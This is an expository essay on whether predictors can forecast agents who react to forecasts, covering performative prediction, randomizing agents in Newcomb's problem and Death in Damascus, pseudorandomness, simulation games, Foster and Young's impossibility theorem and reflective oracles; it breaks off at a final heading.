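If a predictor has to announce its forecast to a contrary agent, neither of the two possible forecasts will come true, so more computing power doesn't help. Economists have worried about a similar problem since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued against economic forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that he thought any forecast published with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself.

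Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections from the same year, replied that a forecaster can take the reaction into account. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a percentage point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. To find a forecast P that comes true, the pollster solves:

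P = 60 − 0.5 × (P − 50)

The answer is about 56.7%. If the pollster publishes that figure, some supporters stay at home and the candidate gets 56.7%.

There is always a forecast that comes true even after the agents learn it if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same fixed limits. Suppose a graph shows the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100%, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of outcomes can't start below the diagonal or end above it. Since the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

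Even if a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

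Scriven objected that voters' reactions may not be continuous. Suppose a candidate has 52% support but loses five percentage points if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% produces a result of 47%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no forecast comes true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think that real reactions are so seldom continuous that the 1954 results rarely apply. Despite such objections, Grunberg still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction.

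If a predictor must announce either "one box" or "two boxes", an agent that hears the prediction and does the opposite will make either forecast wrong. But suppose the predictor can announce a probability p of one-boxing, and the agent responds by one-boxing with probability 1 − p. The forecast p = 0.5 is then correct.

An agent that reacts less strongly can leave room for a more informative forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula in which an event becomes less certain as the forecast gets closer to 0 or 1. Applied to an agent that would otherwise one-box with probability 0.9, the formula gives:

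new probability = 0.9 − 1.6 × (forecast − 0.5)²

If the predictor announces 90%, the probability falls to about 64%. If it announces 77.7%, the forecast is correct.

A determined defier can still switch its choice abruptly, two-boxing whenever the forecast probability of one-boxing is above 50% and one-boxing otherwise, so that no single forecast is correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can pass many calibration tests even against reactions like this if they choose their forecasts partly at random. Here the predictor could announce 49% half of the time and 51% the other half. The agent would then one-box half of the time, which matches the average forecast, but anyone who separated the two forecasts would notice that the agent always one-boxed after 49% and always two-boxed after 51%.

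Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match the outcomes' probabilities perfectly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast of 50% may be correct as a probability, but a predictor who can say nothing more will fill the right box only half the time. That is below the EDT agent's threshold of 0.5005, so the predictor isn't accurate enough for Newcomb's problem.

### Whether defiance shows which agent is stronger

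*Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) explains what it is like to face a much more competent adversary by picturing one agent inside another. In Habryka's extreme case, the stronger agent can predict with little effort everything the weaker one will do, including how it will react to being predicted. The stronger agent "contains" the weaker one and can treat it like any other part of the environment, so it only has to search for the action that leads to the best result once the weaker agent has reacted. Habryka uses "diagonalizing" broadly, for the whole process of modelling an opponent to exploit it.

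He uses rock, paper, scissors to argue that two agents can't both predict each other perfectly if both play to win. If A foresees that B will play rock, A plays paper. But B foresees the paper and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong. The same contradiction arises whichever move A foresees. Like Lewis and Richardson's reply, the argument shows that two opponents can't each choose in response to the other's final choice.

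Vladimir Nesov, whose 2012 post is the earliest use of the term that Habryka could find, argues in the comments on *Diagonalization* that there is probably no useful ranking of agents in which the stronger can predict the weaker but never the other way round. Agents can reason about each other, and about each other's predictions, without either containing the other. He compares them to a Python program that prints a Java program that in turn prints the Python program, where neither program is bigger. Problems arise only if one agent sets out to act against the other's prediction, and even that doesn't show which is bigger. An agent can even diagonalize against itself, so that it can't predict its own actions.

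Habryka replied that he hadn't meant to establish a strict ranking, though he still finds the picture useful for agents in conflict. Nesov's objection seems right for prediction in general. Two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate, and neither has to be larger. An agent that is told the prediction also needs little capability to defy it. A switch that turns "one box" into "two boxes" and vice versa is enough, however powerful the predictor is.

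### Why defiance doesn't pay in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays hidden until the agent has chosen, so an agent that wants to do the opposite must first work out what the prediction is.

The agent also has little reason to do the opposite of what was predicted. Scriven's condition was that the agent must value every unforeseen choice more than any foreseen one. With the standard payoffs, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw the choice and nothing if it didn't, so an agent would have to value proving the predictor wrong at more than $1,000,000 to meet the condition.

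An agent that two-boxes after the predictor has mistakenly forecast one-boxing gets $1,001,000, but it doesn't need to be contrary to do so, since an agent following CDT takes both boxes anyway. A contrary agent behaves differently from a CDT agent only when the forecast is two-boxing, and then it leaves $1,000 behind to take an empty box. Even if the opaque box had a glass front, so that the agent could see the forecast, it would have no financial reason to do this.

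A defiant agent would do especially badly against the predictor modelled on FairBot, which fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. If there were such a proof, the agent would find it and take both boxes, so the proof can't exist if the axioms are reliable. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent works this out, takes only that box to defy the prediction, and gets nothing.

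## Agents that randomize

An agent can make a predictor fail by choosing with a coin toss or another chance device whose result the predictor can't foresee. This is called hidden randomization, and the agent can do it without working out the prediction or knowing anything about the predictor.

Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not how the device will land. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability q, the chance that its forecast is right is:

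q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If an agent randomly picks one of two options with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and the predictor can't foresee the result, the predictor's expected accuracy is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. It therefore can't exceed the larger of the two. The predictor reaches this maximum by always forecasting the likelier option. If p is 0.7, the best possible accuracy is 70%. If p is 0.5, every method of forecasting is right half the time on average. Greater intelligence may help a predictor find out p, but it can't increase the maximum accuracy.

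The ceiling on prediction accuracy doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence either. A vending machine that chooses by flipping a fair coin is as hard to predict as a superintelligence that does the same, so this kind of unpredictability doesn't support the claim that more intelligent agents are harder to predict.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. The matcher wins a dollar from the other player if both coins show the same side, and pays a dollar if they don't. If the other player shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who knows this will always play heads and win an average of 20 cents a round. If the other player tosses a fair coin each time, the matcher wins half the rounds whatever it does. The player could publish this strategy in advance and still break even on average against a far more capable opponent. (When both players toss fair coins,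 neither can do better by changing strategy.)

To get this protection, the player gives up any chance to exploit a weak matcher. Someone who noticed that the matcher favoured heads could win money by playing tails more often, but a better matcher could then exploit that habit.

To stay unpredictable, an agent also has to make its random choice after the predictor has examined it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can simulate the robot first. If the robot picks its move with a random number generator that Alice can't predict, the simulation tells her only that each move has a one-third chance. If she can predict the generator, she wins every time. Bob could instead pick at random between three robots that each always play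 a different move. Alice then learns the move from the simulation even if she can't predict random number generators, because Bob made his random choice before she simulated the robot.

If the Newcomb predictor examines an agent after it has tossed a coin and while it remembers the result, the agent is no harder to predict than one that never tossed a coin.

### Three rules for filling the box

In Newcomb's problem, whether an agent gains by randomizing depends on what the predictor does when it expects the agent to randomize. Suppose the predictor knows the exact probability of each choice but can't foresee the result of the agent's chance device.

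The predictor might fill the opaque box whenever the agent is more likely than not to one-box. An agent that one-boxes with probability p above one half then always gets the $1,000,000, and also gets the $1,000 whenever its randomizing device selects both boxes. Its expected payoff is $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which rises towards $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half.

Neal notes that in Nozick's 1969 paper, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes. An agent who takes only the opaque box with probability p, and otherwise takes both, then has an expected payoff of only (1 − p) × $1,000. Neal finds the rule unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

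In his 2005 blog post, Aaronson has the predictor fill the box with the same probability p, independently of the agent's coin. The expected payoff is:

p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000

This simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which increases with p, so the agent does best with p = 1.

| Agent's probability of one-boxing | Box filled if p is above one half | Box empty for randomizers | Box filled with probability p |
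|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $1,000,200 | $200 | $800,200 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $490 | $510,490 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following CDT ignores these differences and chooses p = 0 under all three rules, for the same reason it takes both boxes in the standard problem. An agent that treats p as evidence of what the predictor did prefers to randomize only under the rule that fills the box whenever p is above one half.

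Even then, the agent should keep p well above one half if the predictor might misjudge it. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.51 gains $90 on average, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of finding an empty box by less than about one in 11,000.

Under that rule, a predictor's hit rate can also be misleading. If p is 0.5001, the predictor correctly forecasts the agent's choice only 50.01% of the time, which is below the EDT threshold of 0.5005. But it has judged p correctly, and the agent would lose nearly a million dollars by lowering p to 0.4999. Neal mentions a scoring method that would credit the predictor for this by counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct if p is at least one half, however the coin lands.

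Aaronson used his rule to answer people who hoped that a coin, or quantum randomness in the brain, would dissolve Newcomb's problem. A reader objected that the predictor couldn't be 100% accurate about a coin. Aaronson replied that the predictor only has to know the probabilities to make one-boxing the most profitable policy. His reply is correct for his rule, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing.

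Randomizing can also raise an agent's expected payoff if the predictor estimates p from a few simulations. Neal argues that someone may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of their thoughts. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, each with its own independent coin, and follows the majority. If the agent two-boxes very rarely, two simulations will almost never do so together, and the agent sometimes collects an extra $1,000. The agent does best by two-boxing about once in 6,000 times, which raises the expected payoff by eight cents. With eleven simulations, the best rate is about 5%, and the gain is about $45.

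### An agent that knows its own odds

An agent that randomizes may know more about the prediction than we would infer from the predictor's record. In an example from Neal, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first and two-boxing for everyone in the second.

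Out of 100 participants, 40 from the first group and 10 from the second will one-box on average. The predictor correctly predicts 40 of these 50 one-boxers and 40 of the 50 two-boxers, so its accuracy is 0.8 for both choices, far above the EDT threshold.

But an agent that has settled on p = 0.8, and knows how the predictor works, can infer that the opaque box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if the agent one-boxes and certain to be wrong if it two-boxes. These accuracies average one half, so EDT now recommends taking both boxes. Neal's usual conditions for Newcomb's problem exclude this case because they require the forecast to be equally reliable for both choices, given everything the agent knows. For agents that randomize, he considers requiring only that the overall probability of a correct forecast stay at R. The example meets this weaker condition because the forecast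 still has an 80% chance of being right if the agent sticks to its plan.

However, an agent that recalculates in this way won't stick to its plan. When its device tells it to take one box, it will take both, so its probability of one-boxing is not 0.8. A predictor that understands this will classify it as a two-boxer. To profit from p = 0.8, the agent has to choose a policy and follow the device even when it knows that the box is full, as an agent following UDT would.

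### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a problem the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, the agent needs the predictor to be wrong, whereas a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gains when the predictor is right. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a version in which Death visits you in Damascus and announces that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death decided yesterday where to wait, based on a perfect forecast of where you will be. You survive only if you and Death are in different cities, and you value your life at $1,000.

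CDT's recommendation is unstable. Suppose you are 90% confident that you will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But if you therefore decide to flee, you should expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. The two options have equal value only when you are 50.05% confident that you will stay.

Philosophers who follow CDT disagree about what to do at that point. According to Soares and Levinstein, James Joyce thinks you may choose either city, and Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells you only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that you choose by flipping a mental coin weighted by those probabilities. You can't predict how the coin will land, but Death can, so you die in whichever city you choose.

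In the 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose your city. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. You will almost certainly die if you choose a city yourself, but buying the toss gives you an even chance of surviving.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's argument that an agent following CDT will never buy the toss. Suppose your life is worth 10, and let a be your probability that Death is in Aleppo:

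Going to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − a)

Staying in Damascus: 10 × a

Tossing the coin: 5 − fee

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, whatever a is. Under CDT, some city therefore always beats the coin, however small the fee. Under EDT, choosing a city yourself is worth about zero, so tossing the coin is worth any fee below 5.

### Whether the coin is worth paying for

Ahmed thought that the case refutes CDT. Lu replies that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict everything except the coin, and that the intuition in favour of the coin weakens once we consider particular explanations. But the agent could simply be a program whose coin is a radioactive source outside it. A predictor with a copy of the program could then foresee that the agent will consult the source, but not what the source will do.

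A blogger who defends CDT makes a different reply in *Dicing with death*. An agent that is exactly undecided between the cities needs something to break the tie, and the result depends on whether Death can foresee this tie-breaker as well as the coin. The blogger's average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Agent following CDT | Agent following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-breaker nor the coin | 5 | 5 − fee |
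| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases because its undecided agent gets hidden randomness for free. The blogger argues that even in Ahmed's case, the one where Death can foresee only the tie-breaker, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided, because an undecided agent is sure to die and any definite choice looks better. No choice is stable either, so CDT may have no recommendation.

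To weaken the intuition that you should buy the toss, the blogger supposes that you must give up your arms for it. If you are confident that you will buy it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo gives you the same chance of survival and you keep your arms. This reasoning is correct as long as you expect to buy the toss, but if it leads you to go to Aleppo instead, Death will have foreseen that and will be waiting there. The plan therefore works only if Death has mispredicted you. The blogger accepts that, among the unstable options, deciding to randomize scores best.

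Other defenders of CDT have tried to make the final decision a mixture of the options. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that one such proposal, by Arntzenius and David Wallace, depends in many cases on miscalculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

The case for the coin seems stronger. Among people who meet Death many times, those who buy the toss survive about half of their encounters, and those who choose for themselves survive almost none. Soares and Levinstein think CDT gets such problems wrong because it overlooks that the agent's decision procedure and Death's forecast are linked. An agent that asks which output of that procedure would be best will see that Death waits in whichever city the procedure names, and that only the coin gives it a chance of surviving.

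This doesn't mean a decision theory should value randomness for its own sake. An agent asking the same question would refuse a free coin in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of taking only that box. Flipping a fair coin would lower the agent's expected payoff by $499,500. The coin is valuable in Damascus because the agent dies if the forecast is correct.

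### Chance and pseudorandomness

Something that looks random to an agent may be easy for a predictor to foresee. Neal gives the example of taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the answer until you do the sum, but a predictor with a phone book can work it out beforehand. Even a coin follows ordinary mechanics once it leaves your hand, and Neal points out that a predictor who simulates your surroundings in enough detail might simulate the coin too.

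Quantum measurements offer much better protection. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explains that, by a theorem of the physicist John Bell, earlier events can't have fixed the results of certain measurements unless particles communicate faster than light. Cryptographers can use this to turn a small number of random bits into many more and test the output. If the bits pass, they must be close to perfectly random, unless separated devices are coordinated in a way that biases them. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft takes that possibility seriously, but Aaronson doesn't. If Aaronson is right, no physical predictor can foresee these bits, however much computing power it has.

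Most computer programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. A generator is secure against bounded observers if nobody with a feasible amount of computing power and no access to the seed can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, just as nobody has proved that the trillion scrambles have no shortcut.

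An agent that one-boxes when the next bit is 1 can therefore limit a predictor without the seed to about 50% accuracy, even if the predictor knows everything else about the program. A predictor with the seed can calculate the bit and will be right every time. Unlike the trillion scrambles, this calculation takes a fraction of a second, so the only difficulty is getting the seed.

With enough computing power, a predictor that has seen some earlier output can recover the seed by trying every possible value and comparing the results with that output. A 40-bit seed has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a predictor can test in less than 20 minutes at a billion per second. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷, far too many for any realistic search. If the predictor has seen no output, it can't determine the seed even with unlimited computing power, and about half of the possible seeds lead to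 each choice.

A program must draw fresh randomness after it is copied to stay unpredictable to someone who has the copy. A longer seed doesn't help if the copy contains it. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms, and doubts that replacing the atoms with a pseudorandom simulation would take away its free will. Even if he is right, a predictor who had the seed could then compute the robot's random numbers.

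A long record of correct forecasts is evidence that the predictor can foresee an agent's attempts at randomness. In Leslie's (1991) variant of Newcomb's problem, the chooser has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often deciding "as randomly as I could", and the predictor has been right every time. If 20 of those choices had depended on fair coin flips that the predictor couldn't foresee, the chance of a perfect record would have been about one in a million. The chooser should conclude that trying to be random didn't make the choices unpredictable, which isn't surprising, since people imitate chance poorly.

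### Simulating a partner who can randomize

Hidden randomness can also hurt an agent that needs someone to trust it. Kovařík and colleagues study a game in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends the money, the robot can either cooperate, which earns her and Bob $20,000 each, or steal all $100,000. If she refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. Alice refuses if she has no way to predict the robot, because Bob would profit most by sending one that steals.

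Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot. In earlier work, Kovařík and others showed that both players gain if the simulation reveals exactly what the robot will do. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts the robot without checking, and Bob sometimes sends an honest robot and sometimes a thieving one. They don't cooperate fully, because Alice is tempted to save the fee whenever she expects an honest robot, but both do better than if she had walked out.

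The benefit disappears if Alice can learn only the probabilities. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, and Alice would still lend the money after simulating it.
2. Bob can keep lowering the probability until lending is barely worthwhile for Alice. If the robot cooperates with probability c, she expects 20c − 100(1 − c), in thousands of dollars, so the limit is c = 5/6, or about 83%.
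3. By the time Alice sees the result, she has already spent the $2,000, so the fee doesn't affect whether she lends.
4. At c = 5/6, she expects to make nothing from the loan and to lose the fee, so she has no reason to simulate.
5. Without simulation, Bob does best by sending a thief, so Alice walks out.

Here the predictor can judge the robot's odds perfectly but gains nothing from it. Bob loses too, because he can't resist adding a little more hidden theft.

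Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot can't tell which level of trust she has chosen. Suppose that under partial trust, cooperation pays each of them $10,000, while theft costs Alice $25,000 and earns Bob the same amount. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice will switch from full trust to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. So Bob won't lower the robot's cooperation rate below about 88%, where full trust earns Alice an average of about $5,900 before the fee.

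In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot but occasionally sends one that always steals, and Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise trusts it partially. With a $2,000 fee, the payoffs imply that 8% of Bob's robots always steal. Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the robot's probabilities never helps in games where the robot sees Alice's move before acting, but it can help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. They also show that deciding whether this kind of simulation adds an outcome that is better for both players is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large cases, so a simple description is unlikely to cover every game. In some games, the players do better overall when Alice can learn only the probabilities than when she can foresee the exact move,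 because the robot will cooperate only if it can keep some things private.

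## Rationality and equilibrium as grounds for prediction

Greater capability sometimes makes an agent easier to predict. Suppose that in a chess game White has a king on d3 and a pawn on e3, Black has only a king on e6, and it is White's turn. White has eight legal moves. Moving the king to e4 wins, and the other seven draw. A beginner might play any of the eight, but a grandmaster who wants to win will move the king to e4.

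In a position with eight legal moves, only one of which wins, a predictor who always forecasts the winning move is right as often as the player finds it. That is 12.5% of the time for a player who moves at random, 50% for a beginner who finds the move half the time, and close to 100% for a grandmaster. The forecast gets more accurate as the player gets stronger, because stronger players choose the winning move more often, while weaker players' mistakes can fall on any of the other seven.

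The predictor doesn't have to be good at chess either. Programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to produce endgame tables, which give the result of perfect play for nearly every position with up to seven pieces. A beginner can look up a position in these tables and forecast the strongest engine's move. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play.

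If White's king starts on e4 instead and everything else stays the same, White has four legal moves, all of which draw. The table gives the predictor no reason to expect one over another. If the player chooses among them unpredictably, the forecast will be right a quarter of the time, however strong the player is.

### What the forecast requires

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* defines a rational agent as having a utility function, a model of its environment, and a rate at which it discounts later rewards. The agent takes the available action with the highest value according to these three. A predictor who knows all three and the available actions can forecast the choice by doing the same calculation, as long as only one action has the highest value.

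A predictor has to reason from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is mistaken. A driver who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed will still head for it. A predictor who reasons from the true state of the roads will wrongly expect a detour.

The predictor also has to be right about the agent's goal. A grandmaster playing a six-year-old may prefer a draw and pick one of the seven moves that don't win. The grandmaster's skill then doesn't help the predictor choose among the seven.

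In most chess positions, the best move is hard to find. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, observed that uncertainty in chess comes only from our inability to compute, since the game contains no chance. The argument from capability still applies here, because a weaker predictor can use the agent's competence to predict its actions only where the predictor can identify the best act itself.

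When several agents respond to each other, there may be no single best act to identify. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet but have forgotten to arrange where. Each gets a payoff of 3 for meeting at their own favourite café, 2 for meeting at the other's favourite, 1 for sitting alone at their own favourite, and 0 for sitting alone at the other's. If both go to Ann's café, neither would gain by going elsewhere, and the same is true of Ben's. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A predictor who knows the payoffs and that both friends are rational still can't tell where either will go.

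Repeated play doesn't necessarily narrow the possible outcomes. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe agents with limited computing power who keep testing hypotheses about how to act, and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. The paper treats a game as a decision in which the other players predict the agent, and proves a "folk theorem" about the strategies such agents can settle into. Folk theorems typically show that many outcomes are compatible with rational play.

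### Perfectly rational participants in Newcomb's problem

Neal points out that perfectly rational participants in Newcomb's problem would all make the same choice, whichever choice is rational, so predicting them would be trivial. He therefore requires the participants to include both one-boxers and two-boxers. He expects much of the predictor's skill to lie in working out which decision method, rational or not, each participant will use.

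Predicting a perfectly rational agent in Newcomb's problem is trivial only for a predictor that knows which choice is rational, and philosophers have been arguing about that since 1969. Suppose a predictor is 80% confident that two-boxing is rational and predicts it for a thousand perfectly rational agents. Its expected accuracy is 80%, but it will be right about either all of them or none of them.

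The predictor could avoid the philosophical question by finding out what one perfectly rational agent chose in the past. If all such agents choose alike, that single observation is enough to predict what the others will choose. But the predictor would need a way to recognize a perfectly rational agent without first deciding which decision theory is correct.

Two agents could be equally good at chess, mathematics and making money and still disagree about whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees that a chess player who misses the winning king move and gets a draw has made a mistake, but there is no such agreement about one-boxing. A predictor is therefore better off finding out which decision theory an agent follows than assuming that a capable agent will follow the correct one.

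### Why a mixed equilibrium gives only the odds

Some games have no equilibrium in which the players make definite choices. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player randomizes and shows heads half the time. Someone who knows this equilibrium can forecast each player's odds but not which side of the coin the player will show.

A mixed equilibrium is a special case of a tie. A rational player randomizes only between actions that are equally good given what it expects from the other player. If heads were even slightly better, it would show heads every time. The player's own payoffs therefore don't explain why it shows heads half the time rather than 90% of the time.

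The odds depend on the *other* player's payoffs. Suppose the matcher wins $3 if both coins show heads, $1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise, while the opponent wins $1 whenever the coins differ. Let q be the probability that the opponent shows heads. The matcher is willing to randomize only if heads and tails pay it the same on average:

3 × q = 1 × (1 − q)

So q is 1/4. To forecast how often the opponent shows heads, the predictor has to know how much the matcher wins.

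### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games, players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn the odds of each other's actions from experience.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day, and the loser buys the winner a treat. A gets an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. B gets a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. The players' tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

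For ten days, B has alternated between tails and heads, and tails seems to be next. A expects tails and so decides to show tails. But if B is a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same thing happens with any pair of definite choices. For both players to predict well, at least one of them must plan to randomize, and that player must find heads and tails exactly equally good.

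Suppose B thinks, from the record so far, that A will show heads with probability 0.127. She is indifferent only if her utilities satisfy this equation:

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake)

Ten days' play can produce only finitely many records, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts by now, each with its own equation. If her tastes could have been anything within a continuous range, the probability that they exactly satisfy any of these equations is zero. So at least one of the players is predicting badly.

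This version assumes that the players care only about today's treat, a case for which the economist J. S. Jordan had used a similar argument in 1993. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It makes these assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires them to randomize over all their actions.
- Before play starts, small random amounts from a continuous range alter the payoffs. Each player knows only its own.
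- Both players maximize their expected payoffs exactly, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- They learn about each other only by observing actions, but may use any learning method and start with any beliefs.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player has learned to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts don't count as failure.

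The proof starts from the assumption that both players learn. Neither can then expect to win much, because their payoffs nearly cancel out and either can protect itself by tossing a fair coin. To avoid being exploited, both have to keep randomizing for many rounds in a row, so both must be exactly indifferent between their actions throughout, which almost no payoffs allow.

How often the forecasts fail is less clear. In a draft of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young wrote that someone predicts badly in almost every period, but in the published abstract they claimed only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time".

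The theorem is about players who profit from outguessing each other, and greater capability wouldn't help either of them. It depends heavily on the assumption that both are perfectly strict maximizers. If a player were willing to lose a thousandth of a cent, they could randomize whenever heads and tails were almost equally good, and the argument would fail. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may find regularities that the players can't use. If each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, their long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium odds, even though neither learns to predict the other's next move.

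A Newcomb predictor is closer to the outside observer. It isn't trying to win money from the agent, and the agent has no reason to keep changing its behaviour to stay ahead of the predictor. It may also be able to read the agent's program, which Foster and Young's players can't do.

### Reflective oracles

Two players in matching pennies couldn't predict each other just by reading each other's programs, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. The economist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a machine can predict a player perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

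*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) showed how equally powerful reasoners could model each other correctly with the help of an imaginary device. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

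This last rule avoids the contradictions that come from diagonalization. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite:

1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle is then allowed to answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

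Fallenstein and colleagues use a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for every such program at once. They describe agents who follow CDT and use the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. When such agents play each other, they always reach a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle can't consistently give either player a definite answer, so it answers both at random, and each shows heads half the time. Each player has a correct model of the other without needing to be more powerful.

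In matching pennies, though, a correct model of the opponent gives only the probability of each move. A Newcomb predictor that used a reflective oracle on an agent built to defy its prediction would also get only probabilities.

Reflective oracles don't remove the problem of several equilibria either. For every Nash equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it, so under one oracle Ann and Ben would both go to her café, and under another they would both go to his. The friends could meet by consulting their oracle, but an outsider who knew only their payoffs still couldn't predict where.

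Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the idea to players who learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if each player thinks the other is tossing a weighted coin, each will respond with definite choices, which the other had ruled out. Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a class of strategies that can all consult the same reflective oracle. The class is large enough to include the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

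This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because the theorem requires payoffs that can vary by any real amount. Wyeth and colleagues allow only a countable set of possibilities, which can be listed one after another, each with a positive probability. Their oracle also influences the players' exact expectations enough to make heads and tails equally good.

No real player has a reflective oracle. A program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that this assumption might be reasonable for members of a shared culture.

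### Assuming perfect prediction

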